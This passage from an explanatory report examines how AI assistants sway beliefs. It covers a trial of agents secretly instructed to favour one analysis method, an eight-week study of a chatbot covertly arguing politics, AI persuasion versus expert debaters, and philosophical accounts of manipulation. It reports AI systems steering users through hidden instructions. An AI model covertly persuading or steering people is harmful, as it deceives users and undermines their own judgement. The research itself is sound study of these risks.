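The calculation relies on random assignment and on the split being the same in both directions. If 96% chose hectares when the agent favoured hectares, and 76% chose dollars when it favoured dollars, the average would still be 86% and the effect still 72 points. But the minimum would be 75% (72/96) for someone who followed the agent in choosing hectares, and 95% (72/76) for someone who followed it in choosing dollars.

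The trial was also small. If we treat its 200 analytical decisions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 86% runs from about 81% to 91%, so the minimum could be anywhere from 77% to 90%. The true range is probably wider, because four decisions by the same person are likely to be related.

Most importantly, the 84% compares an agent that favours one side with an agent that favours the other, but the analyst may want to know what she would have done with a neutral agent. If half of the analysts would have chosen hectares with a neutral agent, favouring hectares raised the share by only 36 points, from 50% to 86%. The minimum chance that the agent's side was decisive then drops to 36/86, or 42%. The trial had no group with a neutral agent, so the 50% is a guess. Leaving out the instructions wouldn't have made the agent neutral, since KIberblick reports that without them, the agent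 picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

These percentages describe a typical choice among analysts like those in the trial. The estimate should be lower for an analyst who is known, for example, to have published papers using yield per hectare. The 84% doesn't apply to the officer, because she had also read the $8,000 figure in the letters.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The analysts were using an agent to help them make a decision. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead measured how people's political views changed when a chatbot slipped arguments into conversations about other topics.

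The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else had a conversation about autumn.

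The covert arguments moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The covert arguments shifted the share of people who would vote for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes might be zero. The open conversation shifted that share by 21 points.

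Many people in the covert group never received the treatment. After five weeks, only a third had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still finished the study without having a conversation that mentioned basic income.

An average over the whole group therefore understates the effect on those who heard an argument. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the covert group made them 51 percentage points more likely to hear the chatbot argue its assigned side. If the instructions had no effect on anyone who didn't hear such an argument, we can divide 0.034 by 0.51 to estimate the effect on those who heard one. Velez and colleagues get 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

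The covert group also rated its chatbot as more biased than people with an unmodified chatbot did, by 0.12 points out of five. This difference was too small to detect in any single user's rating, but it appeared in the average over hundreds of people.

### Competing with professional persuaders

The open conversation's large effect fits other evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade others for prizes or for a living. People in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

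The AI systems moved people about 13 points on this scale, compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and professional canvassers moved them 6.9. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. If a charity replaced its fundraisers with AI, donations would rise by the difference, about 15 pence per person. They would rise by 21 pence only if the charity would otherwise have asked nobody.

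The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached on the AI's methods. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

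Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. So the size of the change in a belief also depends on when researchers measure it. A council officer who reads a persuasive case on the day she writes her advice could act on a view that she won't hold by the end of the year.

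### Why the effects differ so much

A 72-point effect and a 1-point effect are hard to reconcile, but part of the gap comes from the comparisons:

| What the AI system did | What the researchers compared it with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured one analytical option | An agent favouring the other option | 72 percentage points in choices |
| Argued covertly for eight weeks | An unmodified chatbot | 1 percentage point in support |
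| Argued openly in one conversation | A conversation about autumn | 21 percentage points in support |
| Argued openly about British policies | A non-political conversation | About 13 points on a 0–100 scale |

If a neutral agent would have left the analysts evenly split, the first effect is 36 points when measured the same way as the other rows, which is still far more than 1 point.

One possible explanation is that people hold political views more firmly than views on statistical methods. The evidence within each study only weakly supports this. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have settled views about it, and the covert effect was no smaller among people with stronger views. Their open conversation did move opinions on basic income, so firm views can't explain why the covert arguments failed. In the analysts' trial, 60% of those who had taken a side gave it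 up when the agent disagreed, but a side taken a few minutes earlier is easier to give up than a political opinion.

People who have no view yet may respond differently. KIberblick reports that on 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer difficult questions or decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants with AI available almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as those without it, but nearly twice as confident.

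Without the assistant, the officer might have written that the cost was unknown. A researcher who compared only the dollar figures in finished advice would miss that change.

The covert chatbot also said less about basic income, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the open one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it, and the covert chatbot had trouble getting users to do either. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to bring up basic income had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but no larger change in opinion. One long argument may change opinions more than several passing remarks do.

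Attention probably matters too. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the same participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which for some of them had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. These participants' views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. So hidden instructions can work when users are thinking about the subject. The hidden-aim advisers that Nonalgorithmic described also had large effects, and they discussed the decision that users were facing.

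The remaining explanation is that the analysts had delegated the work. If the agent has already written code for one method, an analyst who prefers another has to ask for changes and check the new result, while accepting the agent's choice takes no effort. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though they then completed less.

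No one has yet compared these explanations in a single experiment. Researchers could give every analyst the same arguments from an agent but let the agent write the code for only half of them. If both groups followed the agent equally often, the arguments would be enough to explain the effect. Researchers could also ask everyone to do a similar task a month later without the agent. Analysts who had only gone along with the agent would probably return to their own methods, while those it had convinced would be more likely to keep the new ones.

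The officer's situation is more like the analysts' than the voters'. She had no firm view on the price of a heater, she was working on that question, and she had asked the assistant to do the research. I expect the assistant influenced her dollar figure a lot and her opinion of clean-air rules much less.

### Measuring influence inside an organisation

The simplest experiment a council can run is to withhold the assistant at random. For each new piece of advice, someone tosses a coin to decide whether the officer may use the assistant, and the council later compares the two sets of advice. The council has to choose beforehand which outcome to compare, such as whether the advice recommends a proposal or what cost it gives.

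Suppose the council does this for 60 pieces of advice, 30 with the assistant and 30 without, and about half recommend the proposal. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 13 points, so the margin of error is about 25 points. The council could detect an influence of 36 points, but not one of 1 point. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take more than 38,000 pieces of advice.

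Recording views first makes the comparison more precise. Suppose officers' cost estimates have a standard deviation of $2,000, and their first and final estimates correlate at 0.8. Adjusting for the first estimate multiplies the unexplained standard deviation by √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, which lowers it to $1,200. With the same 60 pieces of advice, the margin of error shrinks from about $1,000 to about $600. Officers in both groups must record a first estimate, because writing one down might make them harder to influence. If it does, the council will measure a smaller influence than the assistant has in ordinary work.

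If the assistant is withheld, officers who dislike working without it might keep some tasks out of the trial or use an AI system on their own phones. The council should compare the groups as the coin toss assigned them, not by what officers actually used, since the most eager users would be the ones who broke the rules. This comparison will usually understate the assistant's influence, as it did when many of the covert chatbot's users never heard its arguments.

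If officers share drafts, one who uses the assistant could pass its figure to a colleague who doesn't. The council can avoid much of this by assigning the assistant to whole teams. *A Pragmatic Evaluation of Software Engineering AI Tooling* describes how the online marketplace company Adevinta gave each of 14 teams (77 engineers in total) one of three AI tools for four weeks. The aim was to find the most useful tool, but an organisation could measure influence in a similar way if it assigned the tools at random and recorded what each team decided.

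Seventy-seven people in 14 teams provide less information than 77 people working separately, because teammates tend to resemble one another. With an average of 5.5 people per team and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates, the sample provides as much information as 77 / (1 + 4.5 × 0.1), or about 53, independent people. With only one team in each group, the council couldn't separate the assistant's effect from any other difference between the teams. If every team will eventually get the assistant, the council can draw lots for the order and use the teams still waiting as the comparison.

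Teams that use the same assistant can't serve as a check on one another. Suppose two analysts without AI each choose at random between two options on four decisions. They will make the same four choices about 6% of the time (1 in 16). If both use an agent with the same preferences, and each follows it 86% of the time, they will agree on any one decision 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four 33% of the time. A manager could easily mistake the extra agreement for independent confirmation.

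Organisations have begun to run experiments on AI at work, though often for purposes other than measuring influence. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (2026) is a trial, registered by Harvard Business School researchers, of how the design and governance of AI agents in a large company affect quality and productivity. Such a trial could also measure influence if the company kept people's recommendations and compared their direction as well as their quality.

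For the clean-air advice, the council could give the same file to 80 officers from other councils, divided at random into four groups of 20. Suppose 16 officers given both the letters and the assistant write $8,000, as do 15 given only the letters, 14 given only the assistant and 1 given neither. The letters and the assistant together raise the share writing $8,000 by 75 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20, so the council could be confident that the two sources matter. For officers who already have the letters, the assistant adds 5 points, with a margin of about 26, so the assistant might make no difference to them or might change the figure for nearly a third.

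## Judging who is the author and whether the influence was manipulation

Even after tracing the $8,000 figure and testing the assistant, the officer may not know whether a resident is the author of a letter that Claude drafted, or whether anyone manipulated her. The answers depend partly on what "author" and "manipulation" mean, and philosophers disagree about both. She also needs to know whether the advice is still her own, because the councillors will hold her responsible for it.

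### Whose words are in a letter

So far, this report has used "author" to mean whoever or whatever chose the words, so Claude is the author of a letter it drafted. But readers usually also expect an author to have had the thoughts the text expresses and to take responsibility for it.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum essay from 2025, argues that a language model can't give testimony. Someone who gives testimony tells other people something in her own name. They can ask her how she knows it, and trust her less in future if she was wrong. Nobody vouches for a model's text in this way. According to the essay, the text isn't the testimony of the person who shares it either, and this would remain true even if models had minds.

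One of the essay's examples resembles the officer's problem. Carol and Bob both accuse Alice, but each is relying on Eve. Anyone who can question them will discover that Eve is the only witness. The officer had two sources for the $8,000 figure, but couldn't discover by questioning the assistant that both relied on the same study.

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, describes Freiman's proposal to treat beliefs that come from an AI assistant as a separate class, "technology-based" beliefs. They differ from beliefs based on testimony because the source isn't human, and from beliefs based on instruments, such as thermometers, because the content arrives in ordinary language.

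The letters are a harder case, because each is signed by a resident whom the officer can phone. This suggests that a person can become the author of a text by adopting it, as a mayor does when she delivers a speech that an aide wrote. The labelling exception for reviewed text in the EU's AI Act is close to this view. When a resident has adopted a letter, the officer knows whom to ask about it, but she can infer less about what the resident thinks, because people also sign things they have barely read.

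Third, a text may have no single author. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, proposes a *hybrid authorship graph*, in which points stand for people, models and texts, and arrows show who or what contributed to each text. If a model learned from a document, an arrow runs from the document to the model. A graph of the officer's advice would lead from the engineering firm's study to the campaign pages, then to the model, the assistant's answer and the officer.

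Such a graph can grow to include everyone whose writing helped train the model, and it doesn't show which of them should answer for the result. Srivastava therefore also proposes a *proof of interaction*, a signed record that a person took part in producing the text. Every text would then be traceable to at least one accountable human. The record would show that the person edited something, but not that they thought about it, and Srivastava concedes that people could fake the edits.

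Srivastava also suggests measuring uncertainty about who wrote a text by its *authorship entropy*. For each possible author, we multiply the probability that they wrote the text by the logarithm of that probability, then add up the results and reverse the sign. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 50% chance that a resident wrote a letter, 25% that Claude did and 25% that ChatGPT did. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.5 bits. It falls to zero if she learns that the resident wrote it alone. But the formula assumes that each text has only one author, so it doesn't fit a letter for which the resident supplied the opinion and Claude the words, even if the officer knows exactly who contributed what.

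### What people approve when they approve a draft

The idea that people become authors by adopting a text assumes that they know what they are adopting. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, collected evidence on this from 1,501 adults in the UK. For each of three political proposals, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph, and the participants edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

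Participants edited only 23% of the AI drafts, and most of those edits were minor. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI version to the paragraph they had already written themselves, so they weren't just saving effort.

On scales from 0 to 100, readers of the AI versions saw the same writers as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative. Participants had approved the AI's sentences, but they welcomed only some of these changes in how they came across. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making their writing seem clearer at 81 out of 100, but gave only 35 to making it seem more extreme.

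Few participants changed the AI text much, which fits the view that such text isn't testimony. According to the forum essay, the objection weakens only as a person changes more of the text. But in about a third of all cases, participants preferred the AI version because they thought it reflected their opinion better than their own words did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the text expresses nobody's thinking. A resident who struggles to write may represent herself better by choosing a good AI draft than by writing her own.

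For the same reason, some of what the researchers call distortion may be correction. They compared each AI version with the impression given by the person's own paragraph, which may have understated how strongly she felt. Such understatement can't easily explain why the AI versions also made people seem more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually hesitant gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. The officer can therefore learn which side a resident is on from an AI-assisted letter, but can learn much less about how sure she is.

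Röttger and colleagues then tested whether people accept such drafts because they don't know what AI does to them. In a new study with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They saw it before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the drafts or preferred them, so the researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. However, a writer could believe a warning about a general tendency without being able to see that tendency in a particular paragraph.

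Changing the model's output worked better, although telling models to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the shift towards extremity. The researchers cut the shift from 7.4 points to 3.4 with a method called *reranking*. They trained one program to predict how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph, and another to predict, from the writer's list of reasons, how extreme readers would find her own paragraph. The model wrote several drafts, and the software picked the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's.

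The share of people who preferred the AI version to their own fell from 59% to 49% with these drafts, probably because the drafts also made them seem less confident and less clear. Readers tend to see confident writers as extreme (the correlation was 0.60), so it is hard to make a writer seem less extreme without also making them seem less confident. A company that competes for users has little reason to offer the more faithful drafts.

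The changes also affect how readers treat writers and how far they are persuaded. In one experiment, readers could give part of a 20p payment to a paragraph's writer, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. They gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. In another, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further than unassisted ones did. This advantage was 2.87 points where AI had changed the impression of the writer a lot, and was not significant where AI had changed it little. AI had changed weak paragraphs the most, so better writing may explain part of the advantage.

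When counting opinions, the officer can treat a resident who read a draft and agreed with it as its author, because the position is hers. If the strength of her feeling matters, the officer should ask her. If 300 letters give the same reason for opposing the rule, the chain of contributions matters more than the signatures, because it may show that the residents got the reason from one source.

### What counts as manipulation

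Most philosophers place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can assess, and coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists tactics as different as exaggeration, guilt trips and constant nagging, and no definition easily covers them all.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides, in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Lying is one method. They also call placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulative, even if the benefit might justify it. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it openly helps people think.

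The obvious objection is that people usually notice nagging and guilt trips. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who uses these tactics openly has probably tried to hide a strategy and failed. That seems wrong about a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times, because he isn't trying to hide anything.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be secret. On Klenk's account, manipulators influence people towards some goal but don't choose their methods in order to show those people reasons. A politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is still manipulating, because she would switch to bad arguments if those worked better. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness", but *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) calls it "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

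Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. In 1996 he described it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it settles on something less relevant to the choice, so a person can manipulate with true statements. His 2025 version treats manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. It adds the mistake of giving in to pressure against one's better judgement, which covers nagging.

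### Whether it takes an intention

Susser and colleagues require an intention for influence to count as manipulation, as does Noggle's original account. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as centred on the person who exerts the influence. Klenk requires only a purpose, and a system can have a purpose that no individual intended. For example, YouTube's recommendations have the function of keeping people watching, whether or not any engineer wanted a particular viewer to see an extremist video.

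Even among humans, the intention to manipulate may not be conscious. The philosopher Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty and seem manipulative, though Joan would sincerely deny that she was trying to make anyone feel guilty. Marcia Baron argues that, for manipulation, it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it.

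The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether software can manipulate people when it tries many versions of a page and keeps whichever sells the most. Such software could arrive at tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say it manipulates in a looser sense of the word. Others would trace the manipulation to a designer who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

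This disagreement affects how researchers test models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. Read strictly, that definition would require evidence of a model's intent as well as its effect on people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also distinguishes a stated intent, such as helping, from a hidden one, such as selling a more expensive product. However, it treats concealment as one of several features that need not all be present.

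The table compares the three accounts on four kinds of influence:

| | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | Inducing faulty states of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlabelled paid placement in an assistant's answer | Yes, if it exploits users' trust | Yes | Yes, if the advertiser wants users to think the advice is impartial |
| A state campaign under invented names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A slant that nobody designed | No | Depends on how it arose | No |
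| An honest agent with a randomly chosen lean | Possibly | Probably | Probably not |

Labelling the paid placement would change the result on the hidden-influence account, because users could find out about the payment, even if half of them overlooked the label. It wouldn't change much on Klenk's account, since the assistant would still recommend the product because someone paid. On Noggle's account, a labelled advertisement for a heater might not be manipulation if the maker sincerely thinks the heater is the best one.

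State campaigns are the easiest case to judge. The Iranian operators who wrote under the names of invented journalists wanted readers to believe an independent reporter was speaking to them. That belief was false even if the operators were sincere in what they wrote about the consequences of war.

A campaign can also manipulate an institution without deceiving anyone in it. The philosopher Joel Rudinow imagined a man who pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to hospital. The psychiatrist there realizes he is pretending, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him anyway. Similarly, if the council's rules require its officer to report the number of letters on each side, a company could force her to count 5,000 false letters even if she knows they are false.

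The accounts differ most on slant that nobody designed. On Klenk's account, whether such slant is manipulation depends on how it arose. If the assistant gives too high a price because thousands of web pages repeated a figure, the error serves no function, so it looks like an accident rather than manipulation. But Röttger and colleagues think AI drafts probably make people seem more extreme and confident because developers train models to produce text that human raters like. That slant exists because it pleases people, whether or not it gives them reasons, which is much closer to what Klenk describes.

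Klenk acknowledges the risk of counting too many generative AI systems as manipulative, and suggests reducing it by comparing the method someone used with the one they would have used to reveal reasons. In the officer's case, an answer meant to reveal reasons would have included the study's full range and its source of funding. The missing details show that the answer was poor, but to call it manipulation, the officer would also need to show that some purpose explains why they are missing.

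The agent with a random lean comes from Anthropic's trial, where a coin toss decided which option it favored. The researchers deliberately hid its instructions, and going along with it took the analysts no effort, so this could plausibly be called hidden influence. But both options were defensible and the agent was instructed to be honest, so it is hard to say what false belief the analysts formed about the methods. At most, some wrongly believed that the agent had weighed both options impartially.

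Without those instructions, the agent had a strong lean of its own, which nobody had chosen for this task. An analyst who followed it would be in much the same position as one whose agent followed the coin, though only the coin toss involved deliberate concealment. So an influence can be just as strong and as hard to notice without being manipulation. It seems better not to call such an influence manipulation, because the accusation implies that somebody could have chosen to treat the person differently.

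The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice we should identify the feature of an influence that worries us and ask whether it is a problem. The officer can do this with the $8,000 figure. The appliance makers had the full study, so anyone in their association who quoted the top of the range without mentioning the wiring knew what was missing. If they did it to make readers expect that cost in an ordinary house, and readers couldn't easily find the rest of the range, it was manipulation on all three accounts. A reporter who copied the figure from their website may have been careless in the everyday sense without manipulating anyone.

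### Whether the belief is still her own

Even if nobody manipulated the officer, she may wonder whether the advice expresses her own judgement. One test is whether she endorses the advice on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed this idea for desires, and it extends naturally to beliefs. By this test, the $8,000 figure is her own judgement if she thinks about it and stands by it.

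People endorse things too easily for their endorsement to be enough. The writers in the UK endorsed paragraphs that made them seem more extreme than they wanted. And if the assistant has made costs seem more important to the officer, her priorities will already have changed when she reflects.

Other philosophers look at how a person came to have an attitude. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr discuss two examples from Alfred Mele. Chuck enjoys killing people, and when he was younger he worked to overcome his doubts about cruelty. Sally was kind until somebody secretly replaced her values overnight with values like Chuck's. Both now endorse their desires, but Sally seems less responsible for hers. A natural explanation is that the replacement bypassed her ability to assess her new values.

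Some philosophers think the important difference is that another agent interfered with Sally. The usual counterexample replaces the agent with a natural force, such as a brain disease that gives her the same values. She would seem no more responsible for them in that case. So a slant nobody designed could make the officer's belief less her own, just as a secret campaign could.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, against Susser and colleagues, that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. If so, researchers can't assume that a technology that manipulates people also reduces their autonomy, and would have to test for that separately.

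People get nearly all their beliefs from others, and any test based on history has to account for this. The officer knows her date of birth only because somebody told her. If only beliefs that started with her counted as hers, almost none would. A more reasonable test is whether she had a chance to assess the source, and whether the source would probably have told her something else if the facts had been different.

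Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, try to say when reliance on AI goes too far. They contrast *delegation*, in which a person has AI do the research but decides for herself what to believe, with *belief offloading*, in which she believes something mainly because the AI system endorsed it. Offloading has three conditions: the system's output must help cause the belief, the person must reason from the belief or act on it, and the belief must continue to guide her afterwards. They treat offloading as a matter of degree, so a case that meets only the first two can still be a concern.

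Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an expensive supermarket, and he keeps shopping there until other people, and eventually he himself, see him as the sort of person who shops there. Months later, a friend mentions a cheaper shop that would have suited him better. He feels throughout that the choice is his own. On this account, that feeling doesn't show that it was, because dependence concerns what caused the belief, not whether the person noticed.

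Guingrich and colleagues say that offloading differs from ordinary testimony because an AI system generates or frames a claim in a way the person wouldn't have reached alone. A good physics teacher does the same, so that can't be the whole difference. Contrasting offloading with delegation is more useful. The officer meant to delegate, because she asked only for information about costs. But if her only reason for writing $8,000 was that the assistant gave that figure, she had offloaded the belief, at least until she looked for the study.

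Coeckelbergh's work suggests a test that doesn't require reconstructing the past. He writes about *epistemic agency*, people's control over forming and revising their beliefs. He adapts an example about Claire, who grew up in a racist environment, has learned that her belief in white superiority has no scientific basis, and wants to give it up. Propaganda aimed at her could make this harder. So could influences that nobody intended, such as a social media feed that shows her only people who share the belief, or software that keeps showing her correlations between skin colour and success without their causes. These influences leave her free to change her mind but make it easier to keep the belief.

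By this standard, the officer should ask what would make her change the figure. If she corrects her advice after seeing the full range, she controls the belief even though it came from an assistant. She doesn't control it if she can defend $8,000 only by asking the assistant again. The analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly pass, since they could give good technical reasons for their methods. But if they had never considered the alternative to a method, they couldn't truthfully say they had chosen the method because it was better.

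This test also depends on the officer's surroundings, because she can revise the figure only if the engineers' estimate, or something like it, can reach her. Coeckelbergh stresses that beliefs belong to a community, and that some people have more power than others over what the community treats as true. An association that can pay for studies and fill the web with pages has more control over the officer's beliefs about heaters than a resident with one installer's quote does.

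### Who has to answer for it

Someone who is *answerable* for something owes other people an explanation and, if necessary, a correction, even if they intended no harm. Srivastava warns that AI spreads accountability across the people who write prompts, train models and create data, making it unclear who is accountable. But one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others are responsible too. If a driver speeds in a car whose brakes a garage failed to repair, the driver is fully answerable for speeding and the garage for the brakes.

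In a paid placement, the advertiser is responsible for the message it paid for, and the company that runs the assistant is responsible for whether users could tell it was an ad. In a state campaign, the government and its contractors are responsible for the deception. Editors who published the invented journalists should explain how they check their contributors. The researchers in Latin America who worked in good faith for a Russian front are much less responsible, at least until they have reason to suspect who is paying them.

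Even if nobody designed a slant, several people may be responsible for leaving it in place. The developer could have tested for it. Once the officer reports her results to the software company, the company's decision whether to fix it is deliberate. The officer is responsible for the figure in her advice. Coeckelbergh doubts that people can be responsible for beliefs formed by influences beyond their control, which may excuse her for believing the figure. She has less excuse for publishing it, because she could have looked for the study first.

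In Anthropic's trial, the researchers were responsible for the random lean. In an ordinary office, the analyst who signs a report must be able to defend its method, and the manager who gave her the agent should know whether it has a lean. The developer has a further duty that neither of them can take over, because an agent that recommends the same method to every client could shift the conclusions of a whole profession, and each client sees only its own report.

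People disagree about whether to call such a system an agent. Engineers use the word for software that pursues a goal by taking a series of steps. Used that way, it helps the officer understand that the assistant may adapt to what she says, and that nobody at the software company chose the words or the price in its answer. Writing that "the company told her $8,000" would hide this and blame someone for a choice nobody made.

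In ethics and law, an agent is usually someone who can also answer for what she does. An assistant can explain itself when asked, but it can't lose its job, pay compensation or be trusted less by its neighbours. Calling it an agent in this sense excuses the people responsible. If the officer tells the councillors that "the AI overestimated the cost", they learn what went wrong but not whom to ask about it. She should add that the association left out the wiring, that the software company hadn't tested the assistant's prices, and that she didn't check the figure before she used it.

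## Protecting beliefs and decisions from hidden influence

General warnings do little because a person who knows that an assistant may be biased still can't tell how much it has influenced her. When researchers warned writers about biased suggestions, the writers' views still shifted as much as those of writers who got no warning.

More pointed warnings make people harder to persuade, and can do so even when the persuader is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Without a warning, their agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A general notice that AI systems can be biased reduced this effect by only about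 2%, with a confidence interval from a 12% increase to a 17% reduction. A notice that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed reduced it by 23%. Adding facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the reduction to 28%.

Democrats read a warning that ChatGPT leaned right, and Republicans read one that it leaned left. Both groups resisted the same model more than people who got no warning, so they can't all have been correcting for a real slant. The resistance also made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief completely. The share who did was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest warning.

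A good protection should therefore weaken bad advice more than good advice. Few experiments have tested for this, and the evidence for common protections varies a lot:

| Evidence | Protections |
|---|---|
| Experiments found a benefit | Instructing a model to be accurate, rebutting specific false claims, starting work without AI when there is enough time |
| Experiments found little benefit | General warnings, explanations of AI advice, labels on advertisements |
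| Mostly reasoning | Asking for both sides, opening cited pages, using an independent second source, recording what changed one's mind, most procedures for organisations |

### Before consulting an assistant

The officer could begin by reading the file herself and writing down her view and her reasons for it. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested part of this advice on 393 Americans with a task much like hers. Each person played a city council member deciding whether to drop lawsuits against a company in exchange for its plan to deal with water it had contaminated. They had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and had to write an essay justifying their decision. Some had a chatbot from the start, some had it only for the last third of the time, and some did not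 have it at all.

Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which documents to trust, and lost points for errors. When people had only 10 minutes, those with the chatbot for the first third of the time scored 3.80 on average, compared with 2.75 for those without it. When people had 30 minutes, those who started without the chatbot tended to write better essays than those who started with it. People who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Those who got it for the last 10 minutes made about as many arguments as people who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided.

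If the officer has an afternoon, she should probably read first and ask the assistant later. If the councillors want an answer in 10 minutes, refusing the assistant's help could make her advice worse. But the chatbot in this experiment wasn't promoting a side, and participants didn't have to write down a view before using it. The results support working alone first as a way to think better, but they don't show that it protects anyone from a slanted assistant.

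In Anthropic's trial, many analysts who had already taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed, so taking a side first may not protect people from an agent's influence. A written view with reasons might be harder to abandon than a passing remark.

She can also limit the assistant's choice of what to report. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that analysed medical evidence about a harmful exposure. Their results depended on whether the task called the exposure a vaccine, alcohol or just "exposure X". The gap narrowed when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and when it also explained which measurements came after the exposure.

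The officer could similarly ask for the price in a house that already has suitable wiring and for the full range of estimates, and ask who paid for each one. This helps only if she already knows that wiring matters. Talking to the council's engineers might be the best preparation for writing the prompt.

### Asking for both sides

The agent in Anthropic's trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, according to KIberblick, and the analysts often didn't ask. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the expert's view first or make the best case for each option, but their trial didn't test either idea.

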